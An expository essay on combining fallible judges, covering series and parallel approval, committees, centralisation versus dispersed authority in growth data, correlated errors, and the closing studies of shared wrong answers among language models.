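If only 20% of the seeds are good, the committee should require four votes. A simple majority is best when members are equally likely to make either error and accepting everything would break even. If the errors are equally likely but accepting everything would produce a gain, the best number of required votes, *k*, is lower. If it would produce a loss, the best *k* is higher. In both cases, the best *k* still rises by about one for every two members added.

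Committees use a lot of labour because every member examines every proposal. Screeners in series stop at the first rejection, and screeners in parallel stop at the first acceptance. If half the seeds are good, five screeners in series would examine each seed 2.4 times on average, compared with the committee's five. A committee that requires three votes out of five is worth 0.14 more per seed than one screener, so the four extra examinations are worthwhile only if each costs less than about 0.035. But committee members can all work at once, while a proposal in series has to wait for each screener in turn.

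### Reliable decisions from fallible screeners

*Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) proves that enough unreliable components can make a reliable system. A relay is an electrically operated switch, which may fail to close when it should or close when it shouldn't. Two relays in series guard against a false closing, and two in parallel guard against a failure to close. A circuit that combines both arrangements can reduce both errors.

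Screeners can be combined in the same way. Suppose two pairs of screeners assess each seed. A pair approves a seed only if both members do, and the seed is accepted if either pair approves it. If each screener accepts a seed with probability *p*, the group accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*²)², which is 87% for good seeds and 17% for bad ones. The group rejects fewer good seeds and accepts fewer bad ones than a single screener does. Replacing each member with another group of four reduces both errors further, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

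| Screeners | Good seeds accepted | Bad seeds accepted | Value if 50% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 0.250 |
| 4 | 87% | 17% | 0.349 |
| 16 | 94% | 6% | 0.442 |
| 64 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.490 |
| 256 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.500 |

This layout works because 62% is between 30% and 80%, and other screeners might need a different one. But the layout matters less than the number of screeners. Sah and Stiglitz point out that an ordinary committee also approaches perfect accuracy as it grows, provided that the share of votes it requires is between a member's chance of accepting a bad project and their chance of accepting a good one. A committee of 16 that requires nine votes would accept 99% of good seeds and 3% of bad ones, which is better than the 16 screeners in the table.

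Sah's objection about cost applies well before screening becomes perfect. Going from 64 screeners to 256 adds less than 0.01 to the value of each proposal but requires paying 192 more people.

Communication is the other obstacle. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, observed that in a machine made of unreliable parts, the parts that count the votes are unreliable too. The mathematician John von Neumann got round this by carrying each signal on a bundle of lines, but his design needed 60,000 parts for each original one to cut a component's chance of error from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10²⁰. Similarly, if a clerk in an organisation misreports 5% of the final verdicts, 64 screeners do only about as well as 16 with a perfect clerk, and neither error rate can fall below 5% however many screeners the organisation adds.

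### How strict each screener should be

In the calculations so far, screeners apply the same standard in every arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz also considered screeners who estimate a project's value and accept it if the estimate is above a cut-off they choose. A screener in series can be lenient, since a bad project still has to get past the other screener. A screener in parallel should be strict, because nobody will check what he accepts and the other screener has already rejected some of the projects he sees.

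Suppose a proposal is worth +1 or −1, and a screener's estimate of its value can be off by up to 2 either way, with all errors equally likely. With a cut-off of 0, the screener accepts 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. If half the proposals are good, screening yields an average of 0.25 per proposal. Adding a second screener with the same cut-off doesn't raise this average, whether both must approve or either can.

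If the two screeners adjust their cut-off, the value rises to 0.375 in either arrangement. In series, with a cut-off of −1, each screener accepts every good seed and half the bad ones, so together they accept every good seed and a quarter of the bad ones. In parallel, with a cut-off of +1, each accepts half the good seeds and no bad ones, so together they accept three-quarters of the good seeds and no bad ones.

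| Share of good seeds | Series, cut-off 0 | Parallel, cut-off 0 | Series, best cut-off | Parallel, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Letting screeners adjust their cut-off reverses the earlier advice. When most projects are bad, series approval is better with a fixed cut-off, but parallel approval is better once screeners adjust. They respond to a poor mix of projects by screening strictly, and a second strict screener approves some of the good projects that the first one rejected. Sah and Stiglitz thought that unprofitable projects usually outnumber profitable ones, so they took this as a point in favour of parallel approval. However, their proof assumes that errors have a firm upper limit, which lets a strict enough screener exclude every bad project, and errors in human judgement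 rarely have such a limit.

Screeners in parallel also need a common goal to get these results. If they were rival firms, each interested only in its own profit, each would count a good seed it accepted as a gain, even if the other firm would have accepted it anyway. With 60% good seeds, both would drop their cut-offs to −1 and earn 0.30 between them, less than the 0.40 a single screener could earn.

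### Stock purchases by 609 mutual funds

Organisations rarely track what happens to the projects they reject, so omission errors are hard to measure. Csaszar (2012) avoided this problem in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* by studying American mutual funds, which must report their holdings regularly. These reports show which stocks a fund bought and which it passed over, and market data show how both performed. The study covers 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007.

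Csaszar used descriptions by Morningstar, an investment research firm, to classify how each fund made decisions. One manager ran the fund in 324 cases, several managers decided together in 233, and several managers each bought stocks independently in 52. If a description named several managers without explaining how they worked together, he assumed that they all had to agree. A research assistant coded the funds separately and agreed with him on 96% of them. The descriptions date from December 2007, after the purchases, but funds seldom change their structure, and only four out of 500 did so in 2007.

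To measure errors, Csaszar treated the stocks a fund had held over the previous seven quarters as the ones it could have bought. He called a stock good if its return in the following quarter was at least the average for that list. A fund's commission error was its loss on the bad stocks it bought, and its omission error was the gain it missed on the good stocks it didn't buy. He compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios of the same size drawn from the same list. A score of zero means the fund's error was the same as that of random picking, and a negative score means it was smaller.

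| How the fund decides | Stocks bought per quarter | Omission score | Commission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers buy independently | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| One manager | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Managers must agree | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

All three differences between independent and unanimous managers go in the direction Sah and Stiglitz predicted. After Csaszar allowed for the fund's size, parent company's size, market risk and type of investment, independent managers still had omission scores about 0.16 lower and commission scores about 0.15 higher than unanimous ones. Funds with one manager did not differ clearly from unanimous ones. Csaszar estimated that reducing one error by 0.15 would raise a 10% annual return to 11.3%. But the differences in the two errors cancelled out, so none of the structures did better overall than random picking. Structure and the other factors together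 explained less than 3% of the variation in either error.

The error scores are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. If two portfolios are the same size, the one with an extra bad stock must also have missed an extra good one, so the two errors should rise and fall together. They can move in opposite directions only if the sizes of the gains and losses differ. Independent managers may simply have preferred volatile stocks, which produce large gains and large losses. Csaszar allowed for each fund's overall market risk, but this doesn't fully measure how volatile its new purchases were.

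The difference in the number of purchases is more convincing, although it is partly mechanical, since one fund, for instance, had five advisers who each picked eight to 15 stocks. Csaszar also found that structure made no difference to errors in selling. This fits the idea that the approval process matters, because fund managers had told him that they discuss purchases carefully but sell almost automatically. The funds hardly ever changed structure, so he couldn't compare the same fund under two arrangements.

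### A laboratory test

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to arrangements. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Context and Aggregation*, had 176 people accept or reject images of a circle on a line. Each image was worth plus or minus one point, depending on the circle's size and position, and participants had to learn the rule from experience. They practised on 100 images and then judged 200 more, alone or in pairs. The results below are for the last 50 images.

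| Arrangement | Good images accepted | Bad images accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 85% | 11% | 87% |
| Series approval | 71% | 7% | 82% |
| Parallel approval | 96% | 24% | 86% |

The trade-off between errors is much clearer here than among the mutual funds. But adding a second person did not improve accuracy, and pairs in series did somewhat worse than people working alone.

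This was partly because participants in series became more lenient, as Sah and Stiglitz recommended, but those in parallel did not become stricter. If people had judged as they did alone, with independent errors, pairs in series would have accepted 72% of good images and about 1% of bad ones. Greater leniency should have raised both rates, but only the rate for bad images rose. Christensen and colleagues found that participants in series also became worse at telling good images from bad. They may have relied on their partners to catch mistakes. They also had fewer chances to learn, because they found out what an image was worth only if the pair accepted it.

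Managers in real organisations may even adjust in the wrong direction. Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien's *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation* cites research by Reitzig and Maciejovsky, who found that middle managers pass fewer ideas up in steeper hierarchies. This adds to the omission errors that series approval already causes. An organisation that adds a level of approval therefore can't count on its screeners to compensate by becoming more lenient.

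### Unequal screeners and changing proposals

The simple formulas also assume that screeners are independent and equally able. A second screener who always repeats the first one's verdict adds nothing, and one who shares the first one's biases adds less than the formulas imply.

Differences in ability can matter even more. Suppose one screener accepts 90% of good seeds and 10% of bad ones, while the other accepts 70% and 50%. On average, they still accept 80% of good seeds and 30% of bad ones. Csaszar defends the assumption of equal ability by arguing that mixed groups behave like uniform ones on average. This is nearly true of acceptance rates: in series, the unequal pair accepts 63% of good seeds and the equal pair 64%. But if half the seeds are good, the unequal pair is worth 0.29 in series and 0.21 in parallel, while the better screener alone is worth 0.40. If the organisation can tell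 which screener is better, it should let her decide alone.

Sah and Stiglitz's basic model also lets an organisation accept as many projects as it likes. A ministry that needs one seed for all ten districts has to find the best candidate, so approving several good ones isn't enough.

The proposals may also change, because inventors respond to their chances of approval. With the original screeners, a good seed is about seven times as likely as a bad one to pass series approval, but less than twice as likely to pass parallel approval. If inventors earn something only when a project is accepted, series approval gives them a stronger reason to work on good projects. Sah and Stiglitz found that parallel approval can attract the better mix, but only if screeners are strict and inventors also earn enough from rejected projects. With the stricter screeners described earlier, who accept 70% of good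 seeds and 20% of bad ones, inventors' earnings from a rejected project would have to be at least 1.4 times the extra they get when a project is accepted.

Series approval may also discourage the most original work. Sah suggested that experts find unfamiliar ideas harder to explain to one another and are more likely to reject good ones. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options before one of them reversed its decision. The paper became a landmark in finance, but it might never have appeared if every journal had needed to approve it. Inventors who expect rejection are unlikely to spend years on unusual ideas, and the proposals they never submit will not appear in an organisation's records of rejected proposals.

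## Spreading authority to lower the risk of a general failure

Extra approvals make a ministry less likely to choose a bad seed. But when it does choose one, the crop fails in all ten districts, whereas a district that chooses badly for itself loses only its own harvest. Dividing the decision therefore limits the damage from each mistake, even if the districts have no better information or judgement than the ministry. The argument assumes that the districts' mistakes are independent.

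### The same average with a smaller spread

Suppose the result of one seed choice has variance σ², the average squared distance of results from their mean. If the ministry chooses once for all *n* districts, their average result also has variance σ². If the districts choose independently, the variances of their results add, so the total has variance *n*σ². The average is the total divided by *n*, so its variance is *n*σ²/*n*², or σ²/*n*. The expected result is the same in both cases.

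Suppose every seed choice has a 10% chance of failing, whoever makes it. If the ministry makes one choice for all ten harvests, it loses all of them one year in ten and none in the other years. Ten independent choosers lose at least one harvest in 65% of years, five or more in about 0.16%, and all ten about once in ten billion years. The expected loss is one harvest a year in both cases.

The country could also divide the decision among a few regions of equal size. The standard deviation in the table is the square root of the variance.

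| Separate choosers | Standard deviation of the share of harvests lost | Any harvest fails | Half or more fail | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 21% | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 13% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 9% | 65% | 0.16% | 0.00000001% |

Dividing a decision between two decision-makers cuts the risk of losing everything from 10% to 1%, but almost doubles the risk of losing at least half. Whether this makes a country safer therefore depends on how large a loss it can bear. The small figures in the last column also depend heavily on districts failing independently. Districts that copy each other or suffer the same drought will fail together far more often.

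### Losses that cannot be recovered

The country has reason to prefer a smaller spread in the number of failed harvests only if losses grow faster than that number. Suppose the districts with a harvest can support up to four without one. If five or more harvests fail, people eat the grain they had saved for sowing, and every later harvest is half its normal size.

With a 10% risk each year, the ministry has a 12% chance of going 20 years without a loss from which the country cannot recover, while ten separate choosers have a 97% chance. In the first year, expected output is nine normal harvests under either arrangement. By the twentieth year, it is equivalent to 5.1 normal harvests under the ministry and 8.9 under the separate choosers. The averages are equal only if the country can recover from any loss.

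Sah applied this argument to countries. An economy's later performance may drop sharply once its capital, including its people's skills, falls below some threshold. In his example, a country that loses its credit rating may have to shelve projects already under way and pay very high interest for years, while its industry and banks suffer lasting damage. One bad dictator can quickly push a country below the threshold, and Sah thought this risk could outweigh even significant economies of scale in central decision-making.

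A threshold can also favour the centre. If a country has already fallen below it and needs all ten harvests to recover, the ministry has a 90% chance of success and ten separate choosers have a 35% chance. The centre is also favoured when even one failure would be intolerable, since separate choosers are much more likely to have at least one.

### Whether a centre can choose better

Suppose ten districts choose separately and each independently loses its harvest one year in ten, so that they lose an average of one harvest a year between them. A ministry choosing for all ten may be able to afford a better agronomist than any district can. If her choices fail only 5% of the time, the average loss falls to half a harvest a year, and the ministry is the better choice if the country can recover from every loss. But the country would lose all ten harvests one year in twenty, about 30 times as often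 as separate choosers would lose five or more. To make a total loss as rare as that, the agronomist would have to fail about 60 times less often than a district does.

Supporters of central authority have also expected large gains from scale and coordination. Lenin hoped that society would become "a single office and a single factory". Supporters of Soviet collective farming argued that one authority could allocate resources through machine tractor stations, and that the gains would more than make up for farmers' weaker incentives.

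Rulers have long tried to select better deciders. Chinese emperors chose a small group of powerful officials by examination, which they sometimes supervised themselves, and Britain chose small, elite civil services to rule its colonies. Sah agreed that selection by merit is better than bribery and nepotism, but he doubted that it could improve a centralised society indefinitely. As candidates come to understand an examination, more of them pass because they paid for coaching. The tests also change more slowly than the abilities a society needs, and nobody can fully foresee which abilities it will need. A larger group of deciders is more likely to include some people with the right ones. Sah did not estimate how much these effects matter, so his argument qualifies the case for a well-chosen centre but does not refute it.

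The people who choose officials can be mistaken as well. Sah and Stiglitz studied this in a model of managers who appoint their successors. Suppose a good manager appoints a good successor 80% of the time and a bad manager does so 40% of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of managers are good, whoever appoints them. In a firm with two managers who each choose their own successor, both are good 44% of the time and both are bad 11% of the time. If one manager chooses both successors, these figures rise to 48% and 15%. Letting one manager choose both therefore lowers the firm's expected output if a second good manager adds less than the first.

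### Growth in autocracies and democracies

In 1991, Sah conjectured that more centralised societies perform more erratically. He compared a society's leading officials to investment managers who each receive an equal share of its wealth. If the managers are chosen at random from the same pool, having fewer of them leaves expected wealth unchanged but widens the range of possible results, especially when the managers differ greatly in ability. So a highly centralised country might get Lee Kuan Yew, under whom Singapore prospered, or Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda. Sah thought this might also explain why the Soviet economy did remarkably well in some periods but disappointed over its whole history.

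Economists have mostly tested the conjecture by comparing autocracies with democracies. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, and also vary more over time within autocracies. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. Bryan Caplan, in *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, reports their estimate that autocracies have 4.5 times the variance of democracies, or roughly twice the standard deviation.

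Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, found a difference of about the same size in 84 countries from 1960 to 2008. Annual growth within a country had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points in autocracies and 2.6 in democracies. He counted a country as democratic only if it averaged more than 7.5 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

This wider spread explains why fast-growing countries make autocracy look better than it is. Among the developing countries in Easterly's data, nine of the ten that grew by more than 4% a year per person were autocracies. But there were 89 autocracies, and ten of them shrank by more than 0.5% a year. About one in ten autocracies therefore grew very fast, compared with one in 13 of the few democracies.

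Autocracies differ from democracies in other ways that make growth erratic. They tend to be poorer, depend more on commodity exports and have more civil wars. Their statistics are also less reliable, and according to The Loop's *Playing the long game*, their governments tend to exaggerate growth. Easterly tested how much these differences matter. With no other variables included, each additional point on the Polity scale went with a standard deviation of growth about 0.2 points lower. The figure fell to 0.13 after he allowed for civil war, population and commodity exports. With six more variables, it fell to 0.08, which he could not distinguish from zero. Easterly acknowledged that the variables overlap so much that this last test could easily miss a real effect.

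In *Electing for stability*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple compared 98 to 151 countries in each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. They counted a country as democratic only if it remained so for the whole decade. The standard deviation of annual growth was 1.1 to 3.4 points lower in democracies, depending on the decade. The gap was still 0.5 to 2.5 points after controlling for variables that a statistical procedure selected from a list including religion, legal origin, geography, climate and population density. These are mostly lasting features of a country, so the result doesn't show whether wars or swings in commodity prices account for the remaining gap.

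Stable countries may also be more likely to become democratic. To allow for this, Millemaci and colleagues used the length of a population's historical exposure to the Western and Eastern Churches. Earlier research had linked the medieval Catholic Church's marriage rules to the break-up of large kin networks and the growth of participatory government. Using only the differences in democracy that Church exposure predicts, they estimated that democracy lowers the standard deviation by 2.0 to 9.4 points. This estimate is causal only if Church exposure affects stability through democracy alone, which is a strong assumption about several centuries of religious history. When they excluded high-income countries, all the estimates still showed democracy lowering the standard deviation, but they were statistically clear only for the 1980s and 1990s.

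The studies together give good evidence that growth is steadier in democracies, but much weaker evidence that this is because more people share authority. Cuberes and Jerzmanowski (2008), in *Democracy, Diversification, and Growth Reversals*, offer another explanation. They found 208 sharp changes in countries' trend growth between 1950 and 2000, and less democratic countries were more likely to swing from very fast growth to stagnation or decline. In their model, autocracies make it hard to start new firms, so more resources go into fewer industries and the economy rises and falls with them. This explanation also relies on diversification, but of industries rather than decision-makers, so it would apply even if the ruler never made a mistake.

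### Whether good and bad leaders explain the difference

If autocracies are erratic because they depend on the quality of a few powerful people, growth should change when one of those people is replaced. A bad economy can bring a leader down, so Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared average growth in the five years before and after each death, leaving out the year of the death.

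A new leader may be better or worse than the old one, so Jones and Olken looked for unusually large changes in economic growth, in either direction, after leaders died. The variance of these changes was 31% higher than normal for all leaders and 62% higher for autocrats. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, or 2.1 points in an autocracy. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. When they repeated the test with dates five or six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual, as would be expected if the deaths had caused the changes.

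Autocrats had especially strong effects in countries without political parties and no detectable effect in countries with them. This fits Sah's idea quite well, since a ruling party can give other people some influence over the leader's decisions. But each group includes few leaders' deaths, and Jones and Olken warn that it is hard to separate the effects of limits on leaders' power from the effects of how countries choose and remove leaders.

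A leader can affect growth without explaining most of its variation. Easterly compared how much average growth differs between autocratic leaders with how much annual growth varies under a single leader. Average growth over a few erratic years will differ between leaders even if they are all equally good, so he also simulated the differences that chance alone would produce. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points for autocratic leaders. The country counts include the democracies in each sample.

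| Sample | Between leaders | Between leaders, from chance alone | Within a leader's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 countries, 1858–2004 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 107 countries, 1952–99 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 50 countries, 1960–2004 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 75 countries, 1962–99 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.4 |

In three of the four samples, growth varied more within terms than between leaders. The fourth is an exception, which Easterly suggests may be partly due to cutting leaders' terms short to fit the sample period. He also used Jones and Olken's data to check whether changes in growth last, and found that about two-thirds of a country's departure from average growth in the five years after a leader's death disappeared in the next five. Effects that fade this quickly can't explain Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, which grew 3 to 4 percentage points faster than the world average for decades.

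Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, used a method developed to measure how much schoolteachers raise test scores. It compares growth under each leader with growth in the region at the same time and under the country's other leaders, then discounts results that could easily be luck. They estimated the following standard deviations using data from about 125 countries from 1951 to 2014.

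| Source of variation in annual growth | Autocracies and countries in transition | Established democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between leaders | 1.35 points | 1.04 points |
| Lasting differences between countries | 0.72 points | 0.42 points |
| Year-to-year variation | 4.99 points | 2.62 points |

Leaders seem to differ a little more in autocracies, but the gap is too small to be statistically clear. Squaring the figures gives the variances. Differences between leaders account for only about 4% of the extra variance in autocracies, and almost all the rest comes from year-to-year variation. Over a six-year term, luck alone gives average growth under an autocrat a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is more than the difference between a typical leader and a good one. Easterly and Pennings could not distinguish a leader's effect from zero for 93% of the leaders they assessed,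 including Deng Xiaoping, who is often credited with China's growth.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of Sah's mechanism, in which some autocrats are consistently good for growth and others consistently bad. They leave room for a version in which a ruler of average ability makes one large, risky decision after another and has good years and bad years, with all the variation falling within a single term. In the farming example, the ministry's results would vary just as much if the same agronomist chose the seed every year.

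But outside shocks would produce the same pattern, and national growth rates don't show whether a slump was caused by a ruler's mistake or a fall in the price of copper. Easterly thinks the evidence best fits the idea that democracies absorb shocks better, perhaps because their economies are more diverse and their political systems manage conflict better. According to *Democracy versus dictatorship?*, this literature doesn't explain why some autocracies grow rapidly while others collapse.

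### Rule by one person and rule by institutions

Autocracies differ in how many people hold power. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates personalist autocracies, where one ruler or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, where a ruling party, military command or legislature limits the ruler. Iraq under Saddam Hussein was personalist, and Mexico under its long-ruling party, the PRI, was institutionalised. The paper also classes Singapore as institutionalised, although Sah had used it as an example of what one outstanding leader can do.

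In 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, average annual growth was 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. A difference of one percentage point, compounded over 50 years, leaves a country with 64% more income. Growth also varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

Personalist countries might have grown slowly for other reasons, so Blattman and colleagues also compared each country with itself under different regimes. They controlled for worldwide changes in each year and, because countries often change regime during a downturn, for income in the previous four years. Their main measure covers 175 countries and 5,869 annual observations. On that measure, income per person was 0.99% lower in the first year under a personalist autocracy than under an institutionalised one (standard error 0.34). Institutionalised autocracies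 and democracies differed by only 0.03% (standard error 0.35).

The result depends on how researchers identify personalist rule. Blattman and colleagues tried seven combinations of measures and found a statistically clear penalty in three, ranging from 0.86% to 1.10%. In the other four, the estimates ranged from a penalty of 0.64% to a gain of 0.23%, and none was statistically clear. The measures agree poorly, and some classify Mao's China as personalist while others do not. But personalist autocracies did clearly worse than institutionalised ones only in combinations where they also did clearly worse than democracies. Any penalty for autocracy therefore seems to be specific to rule by one person or a small group.

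This finding concerns average growth, whereas Sah's conjecture concerns how much growth varies. The threshold argument could connect the two, because more ruinous losses will eventually lower a country's average growth too. But most of the causes that Blattman and colleagues found evidence for involve incentives. Depending on the measure, personalist autocracies had less private investment and lower productivity, or fewer children in school and higher child mortality. They may also have had more conflict. Investors who fear a ruler will seize their factories have reason to stay away even if his judgement is excellent.

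Regime type is also a poor measure of centralisation, since these studies group France with the more decentralised United States. Elections can make growth steadier without dividing authority, by letting voters remove a leader who has made a serious mistake. Comparing federal and centralised democracies with similar incomes would test the conjecture more directly.

Even a count of the people who share power can be misleading. One of the two measures that showed a clear personalist penalty counts the branches of government that can veto a policy change. Such vetoes are a form of series approval, which could make growth steadier simply because policies change less often. A country with many vetoes can still make every important decision once for everybody, whereas Sah's investment managers each act on their own share of the wealth without asking the others.

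## When separate deciders make the same mistake

Ten districts that choose their own seed will almost never all fail in the same year, provided their mistakes are independent. But if the districts' agronomists all studied at the same college, read the same soil survey and buy from the same merchant, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time (correlated error), and having ten separate deciders will protect the country less.

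### What ten similar deciders are worth

Let each decider's error have variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between any two deciders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total of *n* errors contains *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

When *r* = 0, the variance is σ²/*n*, as in the independent case. With ten districts and *r* = 0.3, it is 0.37σ², the same as for 1/0.37, or about 2.7, independent deciders. Adding districts shrinks only the second term, so the variance stays above 0.3σ² however many there are.

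| Correlation | Worth of 2 deciders | Worth of 10 | Worth of 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Making the districts less alike can therefore help more than adding districts. Ten districts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are better than any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.3.

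Shared mistakes also make a disaster much more likely. Suppose each district loses its harvest one year in ten. In three years out of ten, all the districts plant the same seed on the same advice, and in the other years they choose independently. The correlation between their failures, *r*, is then 0.3. Half or more of the harvests fail in 3.1% of years, which is 19 times as often as with full independence but less than a third as often as when a ministry chooses for everyone. Another pattern of shared mistakes could have the same correlation but fewer years in which every harvest fails, because *r* describes only pairs of districts.

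### Majority votes

The best-known argument for trusting many judges also depends on independence. The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters' errors are independent and each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter's chance is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

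Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. In the second column below, their errors are independent. In the third, one question in five is misleading, perhaps because everyone relies on the same faulty survey. Voters are right on only 20% of the misleading questions and on 82.5% of the others, so each is still right 70% of the time.

| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misleading evidence |
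|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

On a misleading question, a single voter has a 20% chance of being right and a majority of eleven has a 1% chance, so adding voters makes the mistake more likely. A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single voter across all questions. If 40% of questions were misleading, and each voter had a 40% chance of being right on those and a 90% chance on the rest, each voter would again be right 70% of the time, but the majority of a very large group would be right only 60% of the time.

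### How imitation spreads a mistake

People with the same training and data make the same errors from the start. People can also begin with independent information and lose its benefit by watching each other. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch named this an information cascade in 1992.

Suppose a new seed is equally likely to be good or bad, and planting a good one gains as much as planting a bad one loses. Each district runs a small trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The districts then decide in turn whether to plant the seed, and each sees the earlier districts' choices but not their trial results.

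1. The first district follows its own trial.
2. The second can work out the first district's result from its choice. If the second district's trial agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out, and suppose it then follows its own trial.
3. If the first two both planted the seed, the third district knows of two favourable results. Even if its own trial was unfavourable, the odds that the seed is good are 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 to 1, so it plants.
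4. The fourth district learns nothing from the third, which would have planted whatever its trial showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position and also plants, as does every district after it.

The same happens in reverse if the first two districts reject the seed. If they disagree, their results cancel out and the third district starts afresh.

Two districts in a row are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so about 16% of cascades (0.09/0.58) settle on the wrong choice. If the districts had published their trial results and followed the majority, tossing a coin for ties, they would have been wrong 10% of the time. Each district still has good reason to copy. The tenth, for example, is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% if it relied on its own trial. But when districts copy, all ten are wrong together 9% of the time, compared with about six times in a million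 if each followed its own trial.

A cascade rests on very little evidence, so it is easy to break. A hundred districts may have planted the seed because of two trials. If someone publishes one unfavourable trial, the next district will go back to following its own trial results. Districts that share their results as well as their decisions avoid cascades.

### Banks that diversify in the same way

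Deciders who never look at each other can also make the same choice, because it is sensible for each of them. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem in model banking systems. A bank that spreads its money over many assets is less likely to fail, but if many banks spread it in the same way, they are more likely to fail together.

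A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of asset. Each year, each asset has an 8% chance of a heavy loss and a 2% chance of a severe one, independently of the other. A bank with everything in one asset fails after either kind of loss. A bank that holds half of each survives one heavy loss, but it fails if either asset has a severe loss or both have heavy ones.

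| Chance per year | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Diversifying more than halves each bank's risk of failing, but it raises the chance that both fail almost fivefold. The banks owe each other nothing, so neither failure causes the other. In this example, a regulator should prefer the undiversified banks if losing both would do more than five times as much harm as losing one. This is quite possible, because a business that loses its bank can switch only if another bank is still open.

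Beale and colleagues found that the amount of risk banks carried and the differences between their holdings largely explained the expected cost of multiple failures. They suggested that regulators might encourage banks to diversify in different ways, which would let each bank keep some of the benefit of diversifying. Regulators can also make banks' holdings more alike, because a rule that treats certain assets as safe gives every bank the same reason to buy them. In the same way, a crop insurer that covers only listed varieties pushes all ten districts towards the same few seeds.

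### One supplier behind many choices

Sometimes separate deciders make the same mistake because they have handed part of a decision to the same company. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks had each chosen the software independently. Customers could choose to run an older version, so that any faults would reach others first, but this setting did not cover the type of update that failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes and later promised customers more control over when such updates reach them.

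Thousands of organisations had decided whether to buy the software, but a single supplier decided what the update contained and when it arrived. Counting the buyers would have greatly overstated their independence. Asking who can change all of their systems on the same day is a better guide.

### Language models and their shared wrong answers

It is hard to measure how often people share mistakes, because they rarely face the same decision many times. Large language models are easier to study, since researchers can put the same thousands of questions to hundreds of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public rankings of models to count how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

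| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The comparison with random answers exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong answer that independent students would often pick. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by estimating how attractive each question's wrong answers were to other models. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, five times each, and scored every pair's agreement from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (the maximum possible).

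They also measured how similar the models' writing was, using the space a file-compression program saved when it compressed two models' answers to open-ended prompts together. The pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for shared errors, and those that wrote least alike scored 0.086. So models that write differently share fewer mistakes, but still more than chance would produce. This is probably partly because hard questions are hard for every model, but whatever the cause, shared errors make it harder for one model to catch another's mistakes.

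Buying models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that on the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. Even after they controlled for these similarities, more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

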